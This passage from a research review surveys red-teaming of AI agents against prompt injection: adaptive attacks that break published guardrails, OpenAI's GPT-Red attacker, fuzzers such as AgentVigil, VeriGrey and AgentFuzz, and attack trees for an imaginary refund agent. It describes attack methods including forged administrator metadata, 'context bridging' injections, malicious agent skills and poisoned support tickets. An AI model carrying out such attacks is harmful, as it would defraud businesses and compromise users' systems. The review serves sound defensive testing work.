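Four of the 12 defences were tested without tool-using agents. RPO, an optimised system prompt meant to prevent harmful answers, failed in 98% of cases against attacks using reinforcement learning and 96% against a gradient method. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against harmful requests, failed in every case. StruQ also failed in every case when tested on whether planted text could make the model print a chosen phrase. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the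 key. The attacker got past this check and made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo for the other eight. The next table covers seven of those eight, on two models from 2025. The template columns give the share of scenarios in which AgentDojo's standard injection succeeded, and the search columns give the share in which the evolutionary search found at least one working attack within 800 queries.

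| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (delimiters) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeated request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
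| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the search raised this to 96%. The gaps between static attacks and the search were widest when MetaSecAlign was combined with either of the two prompt-level defences, rising from 1% to 99% with Spotlighting and from 4% to 99% with prompt sandwiching.

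The GPT-5 Mini columns are the best evidence for adaptive testing. The template never worked on this model, even with no defence, so a team that relied on it could not have told whether any of the guardrails helped. When the search was used instead, Spotlighting reduced the number of vulnerable scenarios by more than a third and PromptGuard made no difference. Protect AI looks worse than no defence, but Nasr and colleagues left out some of its scenarios, so that comparison is not exact. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it.

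Many attacks needed only a small part of the 800 queries the search was allowed. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was 14 for Gemini with Spotlighting and 46 for Gemini with PIGuard. The hardest combination, GPT-5 Mini with MELON, took a median of 110. A shop could easily run 14 attempts per scenario. However, the template is a single fixed attack, so some of the difference between it and the search comes from the search making more attempts. Separating that effect from adaptation takes a controlled comparison.

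The results cannot be used to rank the 12 defences, because the benchmarks and attack methods differed and Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether each defence could be broken at all, with little regard for the resources required. They also left out designs that set the agent's sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside text, because in most of their scenarios an injection could not have changed the plan. These designs restrict what the agent can do, but they offer more protection than a filter. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about guardrails that rely on a model's judgment, but little about hard limits on tool calls, such as the shop's $100 cap.

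*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of 78 studies, reporting that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against leading defences. The review goes back to 2021, so this figure is not a reliable estimate for current models.

### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, each combining an AgentDojo user task with an attacker's goal. Entrants wrote the planted text in a web form and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was present. Shorter attacks earned more points, which gave them a reason to keep improving attacks that already worked.

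The entrants broke every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison somewhat favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario independently, while the search ran only once and its results vary a lot between runs. Most individual submissions failed. On GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, for example, only 0.2% to 0.3% succeeded. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. A shop that asks two employees to spend an afternoon attacking its agent should not expect to match the results of the whole contest.

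### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI has since trained an automated attacker on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that started from GPT-5.5 and was trained with roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. According to OpenAI, its latest models had already scored too well on the common robustness tests for the tests to be informative.

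In self-play, the attacker trains at the same time as a group of defender models. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack to a file and calls a tool that tries it on the defender. It reads the result, edits the file and tries again.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version, and the program discards the trial runs.
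4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing. The program inserts a valid attack into the defender's task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the original task. Both models then update.

For indirect injections, GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, such as a downloaded report, but not the user's own instruction files. It has a limited number of queries, and it usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace. Sometimes it also sees everything the defender did and the probabilities the defender gave to each token. An outsider who files a support ticket would see much less, so in this respect GPT-Red is a tougher opponent than most outsiders.

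In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one kind of attack, so Wallace and colleagues added defenders with different strengths. When they trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried each successful attack on the other eight, many of the attacks failed. This suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

He and colleagues show how much this narrowness can matter. They compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 69% of the training scenarios at least once, and RL-Hammer broke 33%. But the model was easier to break after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks than on RL-Hammer's. The strongest of three new attacks succeeded in 47.5% of 40 test scenarios after training on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on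 RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's attacks left the model easier to break in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

A likely reason is that the reward was the same for reusing an old trick as for finding a new one. Both attackers had incentives to vary their text, but changing the wording was enough to satisfy them. A team that replaces its personas with an adaptive attacker could likewise collect a hundred successes that all exploit one weakness. He and colleagues reduced the repetition by rewarding successful attacks more when earlier strategies could not explain them.

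Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 public contest in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. When GPT-5.5 wrote one attack per scenario without access to the defender, it did about as well as the human contestants. It did better when it could test its attacks, and GPT-Red did best. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

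GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office that takes orders and sets prices through a chat service. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The successful attack used invented metadata to make a message look as if it came from a trusted administrator. A fake administrator is one of the first personas a human tester would write, but the search found a version that worked on this agent. A tester writing a fixed persona would have to guess that version.

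### From attacks to training

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. On these held-back tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. When GPT-Red attacked it in the setting of the 2025 contest, less than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

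These large improvements make it doubtful that the 90% success rates from 2025 apply to current models. However, the low rate in the contest setting was measured with GPT-Red, the same attacker that supplied the training data. Wallace and colleagues also ran the human contestants' stored attacks on GPT-5.6, and none worked. Those attacks came from people rather than GPT-Red, but they were static and had not been written for GPT-5.6. A new attacker with enough queries would be a better test than either.

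OpenAI's later figures also depend heavily on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an August update to the model's system card gave a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and higher rates for attacks that came through tools and outside content. The higher rates are more relevant to a company that uses the model to read support tickets, because those tickets are outside content.

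Anthropic also routinely uses adaptive attackers. It groups its injection tests by the agent's setting, such as coding, and adds external red teaming and a live bug bounty that rewards outsiders for successful attacks. In a summary of the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive injections in coding tasks had success rates of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If these are shares of attempts, Fable 5 still failed an average of 0.8 times per scenario. Anthropic later reported a much higher rate, 9.26%, for Fable 5.1 with its injection probes off. This does not prove that the newer system is weaker, because any change to the attacker or the safeguards between the two tests would also affect the rate.

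These companies still use stored attacks alongside adaptive testing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (attacks meant to get past a model's safety training) from earlier tests to check that they no longer worked, and ran new rounds of testing with its latest automated attackers.

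## The case for fuzzing

Adaptive attackers can get stuck repeating one trick. Fuzzing, a much older method of testing software, can reward novelty as well as success. In its most successful form, the testing program keeps failed attempts that made the target do something unfamiliar. Teams that already have a set of personas can use them as starting points for fuzzing.

### How fuzzing works on ordinary software

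To find bugs in a program that opens image files, an engineer gives a fuzzer a few valid images, called seeds. The fuzzer picks one, changes some of its bytes at random, opens the result in the program and checks whether the program crashes. It repeats this, often thousands of times a second.

Random changes rarely reach deep into the program, because most damaged images fail its first check. Modern fuzzers therefore add code to the program that records which branches each run takes (a branch is one side of an "if" in the code). When a mutated image reaches a new branch, the fuzzer saves it as a seed, even if nothing crashed. If an image must pass three checks to reach a bug, and a random change has a one in a thousand chance of passing each, then passing all three at once takes about a billion tries, compared with about 3,000 for a fuzzer that saves its progress after each check.

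*NeuronFuzz* (2026) describes a further refinement in which seeds that reach new code get more "energy", so the fuzzer mutates them more often. Engineers call this approach grey-box fuzzing because the fuzzer uses some information about the program's inner workings, while a black-box fuzzer uses only the result. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which uses grey-box fuzzing, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 open-source projects, according to *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

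### What is lost with a language model

Branch coverage reveals little about an agent's behavior because the decisions that matter happen inside the model. The software around the shop's agent executes the same lines whether the agent refunds an honest customer or a thief, so a fuzzer guided only by branch coverage would not count the theft as new behavior.

The model's randomness also weakens the feedback. If a variant makes the agent open a tool it has never used before, the new wording may be the cause, or the agent may do that in one run out of twenty anyway. Runs are also slow and expensive. When Zhang and colleagues fuzzed Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, they stopped at 50 runs for each group of five attack goals because more would have cost too much. Saving progress matters even more with so few runs, but the fuzzer needs a different sign of progress.

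Changing random bytes in a sentence mostly produces nonsense, so fuzzers for language models use another language model to rewrite the text. They also need a replacement for the crash that signals a bug in ordinary fuzzing. For the shop, the refund ledger would show whether an attack succeeded, but not how close a failed attack came. *NeuronFuzz* tries to solve this with a signal from inside the model, which a company renting its model usually can't access.

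### Mutating the attack text

Mutated attacks can break defences that the original attacks cannot. In an early experiment, *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) used attacks and defences from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to protect their accounts and break into other people's. For each of two tasks, extracting a secret and forcing a chosen reply, the experiment started with 80 human-written attacks and 150 defences. All 80 attacks failed against 38 of the defences in the first task and 30 in the second. By mutating the same attacks, the fuzzer broke an average of 68% of those 38 defences and 97% of those 30.

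The target was GPT-3.5 without tools, so these rates are out of date. The fuzzer could also make up to 150,000 queries per task, which cost about $30, while the human attacks were a short fixed list. A more durable finding is that some of Yu and colleagues' best attacks came from seeds that had very low success rates themselves. A persona that never gets a refund may therefore still be worth keeping as a seed.

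AgentVigil (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to indirect prompt injection, using a black-box fuzzer whose only feedback is whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Its seeds are attack templates from earlier research, online sources and the team's own ideas, with blanks for the user's task, the attacker's goal and the model's name. A small language model mutates a template in one of five ways, chosen at random: shortening it, expanding it, rephrasing it, combining it with a second template, or writing something new in a similar style.

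The fuzzer tries each new template on a sample of scenarios. If the template succeeds in *s* of *n* scenarios, and no earlier template had broken *b* of them, its score is

*score* = *s*/*n* + *C* · *b*/*n*

The constant *C* sets how much new successes count. With *C* at 0.5, a template that breaks 8 of 40 scenarios, 4 of them for the first time, scores 0.25. A template that breaks 9 of 40, all of them broken before, scores 0.225. The fuzzer ranks the first template higher even though it succeeded less often.

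To choose what to mutate next, AgentVigil keeps a family tree of its templates and uses a rule from Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Apart from a small constant, the rule is

*priority* = *score* + *K* · √(log(*N* + 1) / *v*)

Here *v* is the number of visits to a template, *N* is the total for the whole tree, and *K* sets the weight on exploration. The fuzzer mutates high-scoring templates often, but each new descendant raises a template's visit count and shrinks its bonus, so the fuzzer eventually returns to neglected templates.

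Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil on AgentDojo and on VWA-adv, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents. They ran ten rounds on each, with three new templates per round on AgentDojo and ten on VWA-adv. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attacks succeeded.

| Benchmark and agent's model | Benchmark's own attacks | Collected templates | After fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
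| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

Both models date from 2024 (o3-mini in an experimental version), although AgentVigil reached similar rates on two models from 2025. Fuzzing achieved nearly twice the success rate of the benchmarks' own attacks, but much of the gain came before it had mutated anything. On AgentDojo, better hand-written templates account for 25 of the 33 points. This result favors fixed sets, since a team could collect those templates without running a fuzzer. The seeds also affected how much the fuzzer could improve. When it started from AgentDojo's own attacks, it stopped improving after about four rounds.

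AgentVigil's attacks were also rather specialised. Templates developed against o3-mini succeeded in 65% of new AgentDojo scenarios with the same model, compared with 34% for the benchmark's attacks. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded in 4% of those scenarios, compared with 8% for the benchmark's attacks. When a defence repeated the user's request after each tool call, AgentVigil's success rate on o3-mini fell to 12%, below the 21% for the benchmark's attacks. Wang and colleagues had selected the templates on an agent without guardrails and only then tried them on a protected one. A shop should instead fuzz the complete system, with its filter and refund cap switched on.

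AgentVigil is also no longer the strongest option, since Ma and colleagues found that their own rewriting attack was stronger against most guardrails when both attacks had the same number of runs.

### Tool sequences as feedback

VeriGrey is a grey-box fuzzer that records which tools the agent calls and in what order. It saves a failed attack if the sequence is new. Zhang and colleagues argue that tool sequences are to an agent roughly what branches are to an ordinary program. An agent does harm through its tools, and a new sequence means the attack has moved the agent onto a path the test had not yet explored, where the guardrails may be weaker.

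Suppose, for example, that the persona is the false supervisor who wants a refund for the $90 kettle. The fuzzer takes the persona's claim of authority as its seed, and a language model writes three variants of it.

| Message | Tools called | Outcome | Fuzzer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed: claims to be a supervisor | Order lookup | Declined | Starting point |
| Variant A: the same claim, more politely | Order lookup | Declined | Discard |
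| Variant B: says that an earlier ticket records the approval | Order lookup, then ticket reader | Declined, no approval found | Keep |
| Variant C: the same claim, with a longer story | Order lookup | Declined | Discard |

All three variants failed, so the ledger shows no difference between them. Only B made the agent open the ticket queue. VeriGrey gives a seed one mutation for calling a new tool, one for a new step from one tool to another, and one for a new overall sequence, so B gets three. If the shop lets the fuzzer file tickets as well as send messages, one of the three might include a ticket, filed in advance, that appears to record the approval. If the agent then reads the ticket and pays the $90, the shop learns that its agent accepts a customer's own ticket as proof of authority, which the supervisor's six scripted messages could not have revealed.

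VeriGrey records each call's arguments along with the tool's name. If the shop counted every new email text as a new sequence, almost every run would look novel, so it might do better to compare only tool names and a few important values, such as whether a refund exceeds $100. It should also repeat a run before trusting a surprising sequence. The fuzzer in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, uses a different signal: it favours inputs that reach new memory entries.

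VeriGrey's other main component is its mutator. A language model receives the attacker's goal, a guess at the user's task, the failed injection and the tools the agent called. It then writes a new injection that makes the attacker's goal look like a necessary step in the user's task, a technique Zhang and colleagues call context bridging.

The VeriGrey tests covered all 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, with up to 100 agent runs per task. The attacker had an average of 8.7 goals per task, which allowed about 11 runs per goal. The table gives the average share of goals that the attacker reached at least once.

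| Agent's model | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

The black-box fuzzer is a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues wrote it because AgentVigil's code was not public, and it keeps every variant and has no scoring or tree search. The tests that switched off one part of VeriGrey at a time are more informative. On GPT-4.1, the attack success rate fell from 70.7% to 59.6% without tool-sequence feedback and to 44.0% without context bridging, so a convincing pretext mattered more overall than feedback. But on the goals that AgentDojo classes as hard, which often take several steps, removing feedback halved the success rate, from 43.3% to 21.6%.

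VeriGrey also made one guardrail look much less useful than the black-box fuzzer did. In tests on a third of the tasks, repeating the user's request after each tool call cut the black-box fuzzer's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but cut VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A tool filter, which limits the agent to the tools that the model listed as necessary before it started, cut VeriGrey's success rate to 17.4% and barely affected ordinary work. These results could help the shop decide which guardrail to work on.

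In tests on Gemini CLI, VeriGrey reached nine of ten attack goals and the black-box fuzzer reached six. One goal was to steal private login keys. VeriGrey twice got the agent to attempt the theft, and the agent's commands failed. Each attempt used a new command, though, and a later one worked. A fuzzer that recorded only success or failure would have registered no progress in those first two attempts.

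Zhang and colleagues then tried OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users extend with downloadable "skills". They took ten skills with malicious instructions from its public registry and implemented a check for each one. Only one of the ten original skills worked, whichever of three models ran the assistant. With up to 20 runs to modify each skill, VeriGrey got ten to work on Kimi K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. A static test with the original skills would have made all three models look safe. The changes were often small, such as presenting installing a malicious package as a routine first step.

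### Flaws in the software around the model

The failures so far have all involved a model agreeing to something it should have refused, but an agent can also fail because of an ordinary programming mistake. Suppose the shop's order-lookup tool pastes whatever it receives as an order number directly into a database command. A customer who typed database code instead of a number could read or delete other people's orders. The impatient customer and the false supervisor both give real order numbers, so they would not expose the flaw however many times they used the tool, and checking the refund ledger would not reveal it either.

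*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentFuzz, a fuzzer for finding such mistakes. It found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of 20 popular open-source agents, and 23 of the flaws had received official vulnerability numbers when the paper appeared.

AgentFuzz searches an agent's code for dangerous operations, such as running text as a program or sending a command to a database, and traces backwards to find which tools lead to them. A language model reads the names of those tools and writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use them. The fuzzer scores each request by how closely the agent's actions match the intended route and how near they come to the dangerous operation, with a penalty for requests it has already tried often.

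If the agent picks the wrong tool, one mutator changes the meaning of the request. If it picks the right tool but a condition in the code blocks the request, a second mutator calculates a value that satisfies the condition and adds it to the request. In one agent, a document-search tool ran part of its input as code, but only if the input contained a particular keyword. A human tester would be unlikely to guess that keyword without reading the code.

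The 20 agents contained 828 dangerous operations. Fuzzing them took 69 hours of processor time in total, and model fees were at most $6.90 per agent. Liu and colleagues confirmed that attackers could exploit all 34 flaws, though 14 of the exploits also had to override the model's reluctance to pass on harmful input. The tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A more resistant model might block some of those 14 exploits, but the faulty code would remain. Some developers had relied on the model for protection that code should provide. For example, the system prompt of TaskWeaver, a Microsoft agent, told the model to reject requests with potential security risks.

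Mutation contributed less to AgentFuzz's results than one might expect of a fuzzer. The initial requests alone exposed 25 of the 34 flaws. Stock attacks were a poor starting point for examining a particular agent's code. When they replaced the seed requests written for each tool, AgentFuzz found only 19 flaws, even with mutation.

AgentFuzz tests for one family of mistakes. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports that a related fuzzer found 36 ways to exhaust the resources of 16 out of 20 open-source agents. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tests for dangers that arise when an agent combines tools. An agent might search for a software fix, download it, save it to a file and run the file. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's web page run code on the user's computer. Across 20 agents with 998 tools, ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of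 which needed more than one tool.

Fuzzing does not replace persona tests. A code-level fuzzer looks for places where input reaches a dangerous operation, so it would miss a $90 refund to a customer who lied, because the refund tool worked as its developers intended.

### Deceptions that need a plan

Fuzzing advances in small steps, and each step needs a visible sign of progress, which a slow deception may not give. The false supervisor could spend five messages winning the agent's trust while the agent calls no tools. A fuzzer that measures progress by tool calls would record five identical failures and might discard the opening that made the sixth message work.

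Most of these fuzzers avoid the problem by mutating a single piece of text. AgentVigil plants one injection in something the agent reads, as does VeriGrey in its AgentDojo tests, and AgentFuzz looks only for flaws that one prompt can trigger. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 83 operations that AgentFuzz had passed as safe and found one real vulnerability. The agent stored the attacker's input during one exchange and ran it during the next, so no single prompt could have exposed the vulnerability.

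Language-model mutators do help with deception, because they can write a coherent pretext. For OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues built a testing agent that converses with the target and mutates its attacks as needed. This makes the agent hard to distinguish from other researchers' adaptive attackers. It could in principle carry a lie across several messages, but the OpenClaw test measured only whether modified skills worked.

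VeriGrey's mutator may struggle when an attack needs an unstated step. The one goal it missed in Gemini CLI was to make the agent schedule a recurring job that would download and run a program. The computer lacked the scheduling software, so the agent had to install it first. The agent could have done this, and it often tried to comply with VeriGrey's injections, but none led it to install the software because the description of the goal did not mention that step.

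Before it starts mutating, ChainFuzzer reads the tools' code, lists the chains of calls that could lead to a dangerous operation, and repairs its request until the agent follows the chosen chain. With these repairs, the share of chains that Wu and colleagues could get agents to complete rose from 27% to 95%. This works when the chain is visible in the code. The false supervisor attack depends instead on a lie that the model will act on, so a person or a model has to invent one.

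## The case for attack trees

An attack tree helps a team organise its thinking about the lies a thief might try, such as posing as a supervisor. Its author starts with the attacker's goal and breaks it down into the steps that would achieve it. The tree is a plan for testing, so the team still needs personas, adaptive attackers or fuzzing to carry out the attacks.

### Goals, alternatives and joint steps

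In *Attack Trees*, Bruce Schneier (1999) explains the method with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is the root at the top of the tree. The attacker could pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so as to open it later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. To overhear the combination, the attacker must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination aloud. Overhearing is therefore an AND node, which fails if either step fails. The leaves are the steps that the tree does not break down further.

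The author then gives each leaf a value, such as its cost to the attacker, and passes the values up the tree. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, because a sensible attacker would choose that one. An AND node takes the sum, because the attacker has to pay for every step. Other values follow different rules, several of which come from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*:

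| Value | At an OR node | At an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | Possible if any child is | Possible only if every child is |
| Cost | Smallest | Sum |
| Time, with steps in sequence | Smallest | Sum |
| Time, with steps in parallel | Smallest | Largest |
| Skill needed | Smallest | Largest |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | Largest | Product |

The author can then change a leaf to see what a countermeasure would achieve. In the safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If a pay rise for the person who knows the combination raised the bribe to $80,000, the attacker would switch to threats, so the cost of the cheapest such attack would rise only to $60,000.

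The rules can give a wrong answer when one step serves two purposes. For example, an attack might need both proof of identity and proof of approval. A forged email costing $2 would supply both, while the alternatives cost $3 for identity and $4 for approval. The cost rule counts the email twice and gives $4, although the attacker pays only $2. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the right answer can take impractically long in large trees with shared steps. In a small tree, the tree's author can list every complete attack.

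### A tree for the refund agent

In the imaginary shop, the attacker's goal is a single refund that policy forbids but the $100 cap allows, such as $90 for the kettle. Three branches of the tree go through the customer's own messages and one goes through a poisoned support ticket. The costs are invented and represent the attacker's time and expenses.

| Branch | Leaf | Cost | Personas that try it |
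|---|---|---|---|
| False damage claim (AND) | 1. Report that sound goods arrived broken | $1 | Impatient customer |
| | 2. Supply a convincing photograph | $4 | None |
| False non-delivery claim (AND) | 3. Report that a delivered parcel never came | $1 | None |
| | 4. Explain away the courier's delivery record | $8 | None |
| Persuasion (OR) | 5. Plead, complain or threaten until the agent gives in | $15 | Impatient customer, hard-luck customer |
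| | 6. Pose as a supervisor or administrator | $12 | False supervisor, fake administrator |
| Poisoned ticket (AND) | 7. File a ticket that appears to record an approved refund | $2 | None |
| | 8. Word the ticket so that the text filter passes it | $5 | None |
| | 9. Point the agent to the ticket in the chat | $1 | None |
| | 10. Wait for an employee to ask the agent to work through the queue | $3 | None |

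A poisoned-ticket attack needs leaves 7 and 8 plus either leaf 9 or leaf 10. The tree has six complete attacks in all.

The last column covers four typical personas: the impatient customer, a hard-luck customer who pleads for an exception, the false supervisor and a fake administrator. Together they test only three of the ten leaves and complete only two of the six attacks. The impatient customer's opening complaint reaches leaf 1, but the script includes no photograph, so it never completes the damage claim. The supervisor and the administrator test the same leaf, so the set is less varied than its four characters make it seem.

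Suppose the shop adds one guardrail that requires customers to take damage photographs live through its app. The attacker would have to stage the damage, which raises the cost of leaf 2 from $4 to $20.

| Branch | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| False damage claim | 1 + 4 = $5 | 1 + 20 = $21 |
| False non-delivery claim | 1 + 8 = $9 | $9 |
| Persuasion | Smaller of 15 and 12 = $12 | $12 |
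| Poisoned ticket | 2 + 5 + smaller of 1 and 3 = $8 | $8 |
| Cheapest attack | $5 | $8 |

The rule makes a false damage claim more than four times as expensive, but it raises the cost of the cheapest attack by only $3. The attacker switches to the poisoned ticket, which none of the four personas would test. Every attack still costs much less than the $90 kettle, so the shop cannot dismiss any as unprofitable.

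This ranking is sensitive to small errors in the guessed costs. If getting a ticket past the filter cost $7 instead of $5, the false non-delivery claim would be cheapest after the change. A shop should therefore treat guessed costs as a rough guide and replace them with measurements, such as the average number of attempts an attacker needs at each leaf. The count of untested leaves does not depend on the costs.

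In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) did a similar exercise for a healthcare assistant. Instead of costs, they scored how easy each step would be to exploit, on a standard scale that runs up to about 3.9. They took the scores from comparable known vulnerabilities. On one path, the attacker had to gain control of what reached the model, in any of five ways, and then inject a prompt. Without defences, this path scored 3.89. Making only one of the five ways harder helped little, because the attacker could choose another. Guardrails against the injection alone lowered the score to 2.22. Making all five ways harder lowered it to 1.62, and adding human approval to those five protections did not lower it further.

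Nagaraja and Bahsi calculated these results without attacking a working assistant. Their method is also coarse, as it gave many quite different paths the same overall severity score, about 7.5 out of 10. It is more useful for comparing defences on one path than for deciding which path is most dangerous.

### Choosing where to test

A team with a limited number of attempts should concentrate on controls shared by many paths, since one failure opens them all, and on controls that are the only barrier on a path. In the refund tree, all six attacks end with the model deciding to call the refund tool, so that decision deserves the most attempts. It is also the only real barrier to someone posing as a supervisor, because the filter would not flag the text and the amount is below the cap. The photograph rule affects only one attack and needs fewer attempts.

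In *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, Christian Schneider (2026) describes a practitioner's version of this approach. The tester picks important nodes from the tree, writes down what each control is supposed to do, and attacks that control directly. To test the shop's filter, for example, the tester would send ticket texts to it without running the agent. The tester then marks the result on the tree and checks whether later controls would stop whatever got through. The tester also labels each node by the strength of its evidence, from "assumed" to tested across several versions of the system.

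Testing a control directly takes fewer resources than running a whole attack, so the tester can make more attempts. Filters and models fail only some of the time, so the tester needs many attempts to estimate how often they fail. If 6 of 40 attempts get past a filter, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 7% to 29%. With 60 of 400, the range narrows to about 12% to 19%.

Christian Schneider warns against multiplying the failure rates of two controls, because the same attack may beat both. In a hypothetical test, the shop tries 400 poisoned tickets, and the filter passes 80, or 20%. In a separate test without the filter, the agent pays out on 20 of the 400, or 5%. Multiplying the rates gives an estimate that 1% of tickets would beat both controls. But if the tickets that fool the agent also tend to pass the filter, all 20 could get through, and the true rate would be 5%. The shop can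 avoid this mistake by testing the agent on the 80 tickets that passed the filter.

Christian Schneider's advice on AND nodes is less convincing. He recommends testing the step with the weakest control, because if that control holds, it blocks the whole path. But any other control on the path would do the same, so a team may learn more by testing the one it expects to be strongest.

Direct tests also cannot show whether an attacker could reach the control, or whether the steps work in sequence. Christian Schneider therefore recommends also running the most dangerous paths from start to finish. Schneider, who sells workshops on the method, explains how to run such tests but provides no evidence that they find more failures, since the failure rates in his article are illustrations.

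### Trees written by language models

Drawing a tree by hand takes time and expertise, and language models can help. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, describe a program from Amazon Web Services that builds trees from an application's source code. It works in stages:

1. A scanner agent reads the code and summarises the application's services, data flows and login methods.
2. A second agent writes a list of threats, each with an attacker, an action and the resulting harm.
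3. For each threat, another agent builds a tree with AND and OR nodes.
4. A text-matching model links each step to the most similar entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.
5. Another agent suggests a countermeasure for each technique.
6. Ordinary code estimates how likely an attacker is to reach each node, then compiles a report.

Simple programs check each stage's output and send faulty output back. They catch missing fields and broken references, but they would accept a well-formed step that makes no sense. People can correct the program's work at three points, all before it builds any trees.

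Leo and colleagues ran ThreatForest with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on seven sample applications. ThreatForest produced an average of 12 threats and about 240 attack steps per application. Three language-model raters scored the results, and a fourth model could lower their scores but not raise them. On a scale where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good, the attack trees averaged 0.64.

Matching steps to techniques went much worse, with only 29% of the matches judged defensible. In one tree for a chatbot, an insider with database access searches stored conversations for personal data. ThreatForest correctly matched the search to a technique for finding secrets in chat messages. But it matched the starting condition, the insider's database access, to a technique for running code on cloud services. A tester who relied on that match would prepare the wrong attack. Matching errors can also distort the probabilities,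 which depend partly on how similar each step is to its matched technique.

The raters also found threats that mentioned components the application did not have. Because ThreatForest builds each tree separately, it can model the same weakness twice without linking the two. A team that counted tree leaves would then overestimate how many different attacks it had listed.

A single request to the same model compared well with ThreatForest. It produced only 87 steps per application, and its trees scored slightly lower, at 0.59. But its threat descriptions and countermeasures scored higher, and the raters judged 63% of its technique matches defensible. It cost $1.33 per application, while ThreatForest cost $7.78. A small team could reasonably start with the single request and have someone who knows the business add what is missing.

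Leo and colleagues did not run the generated attacks, and their scores come from language models instead of security experts. An independent model from another family gave broadly similar scores, but it could miss the same problems. The study is good evidence that models can draft long and mostly plausible attack trees, but it doesn't show whether the attacks would work.

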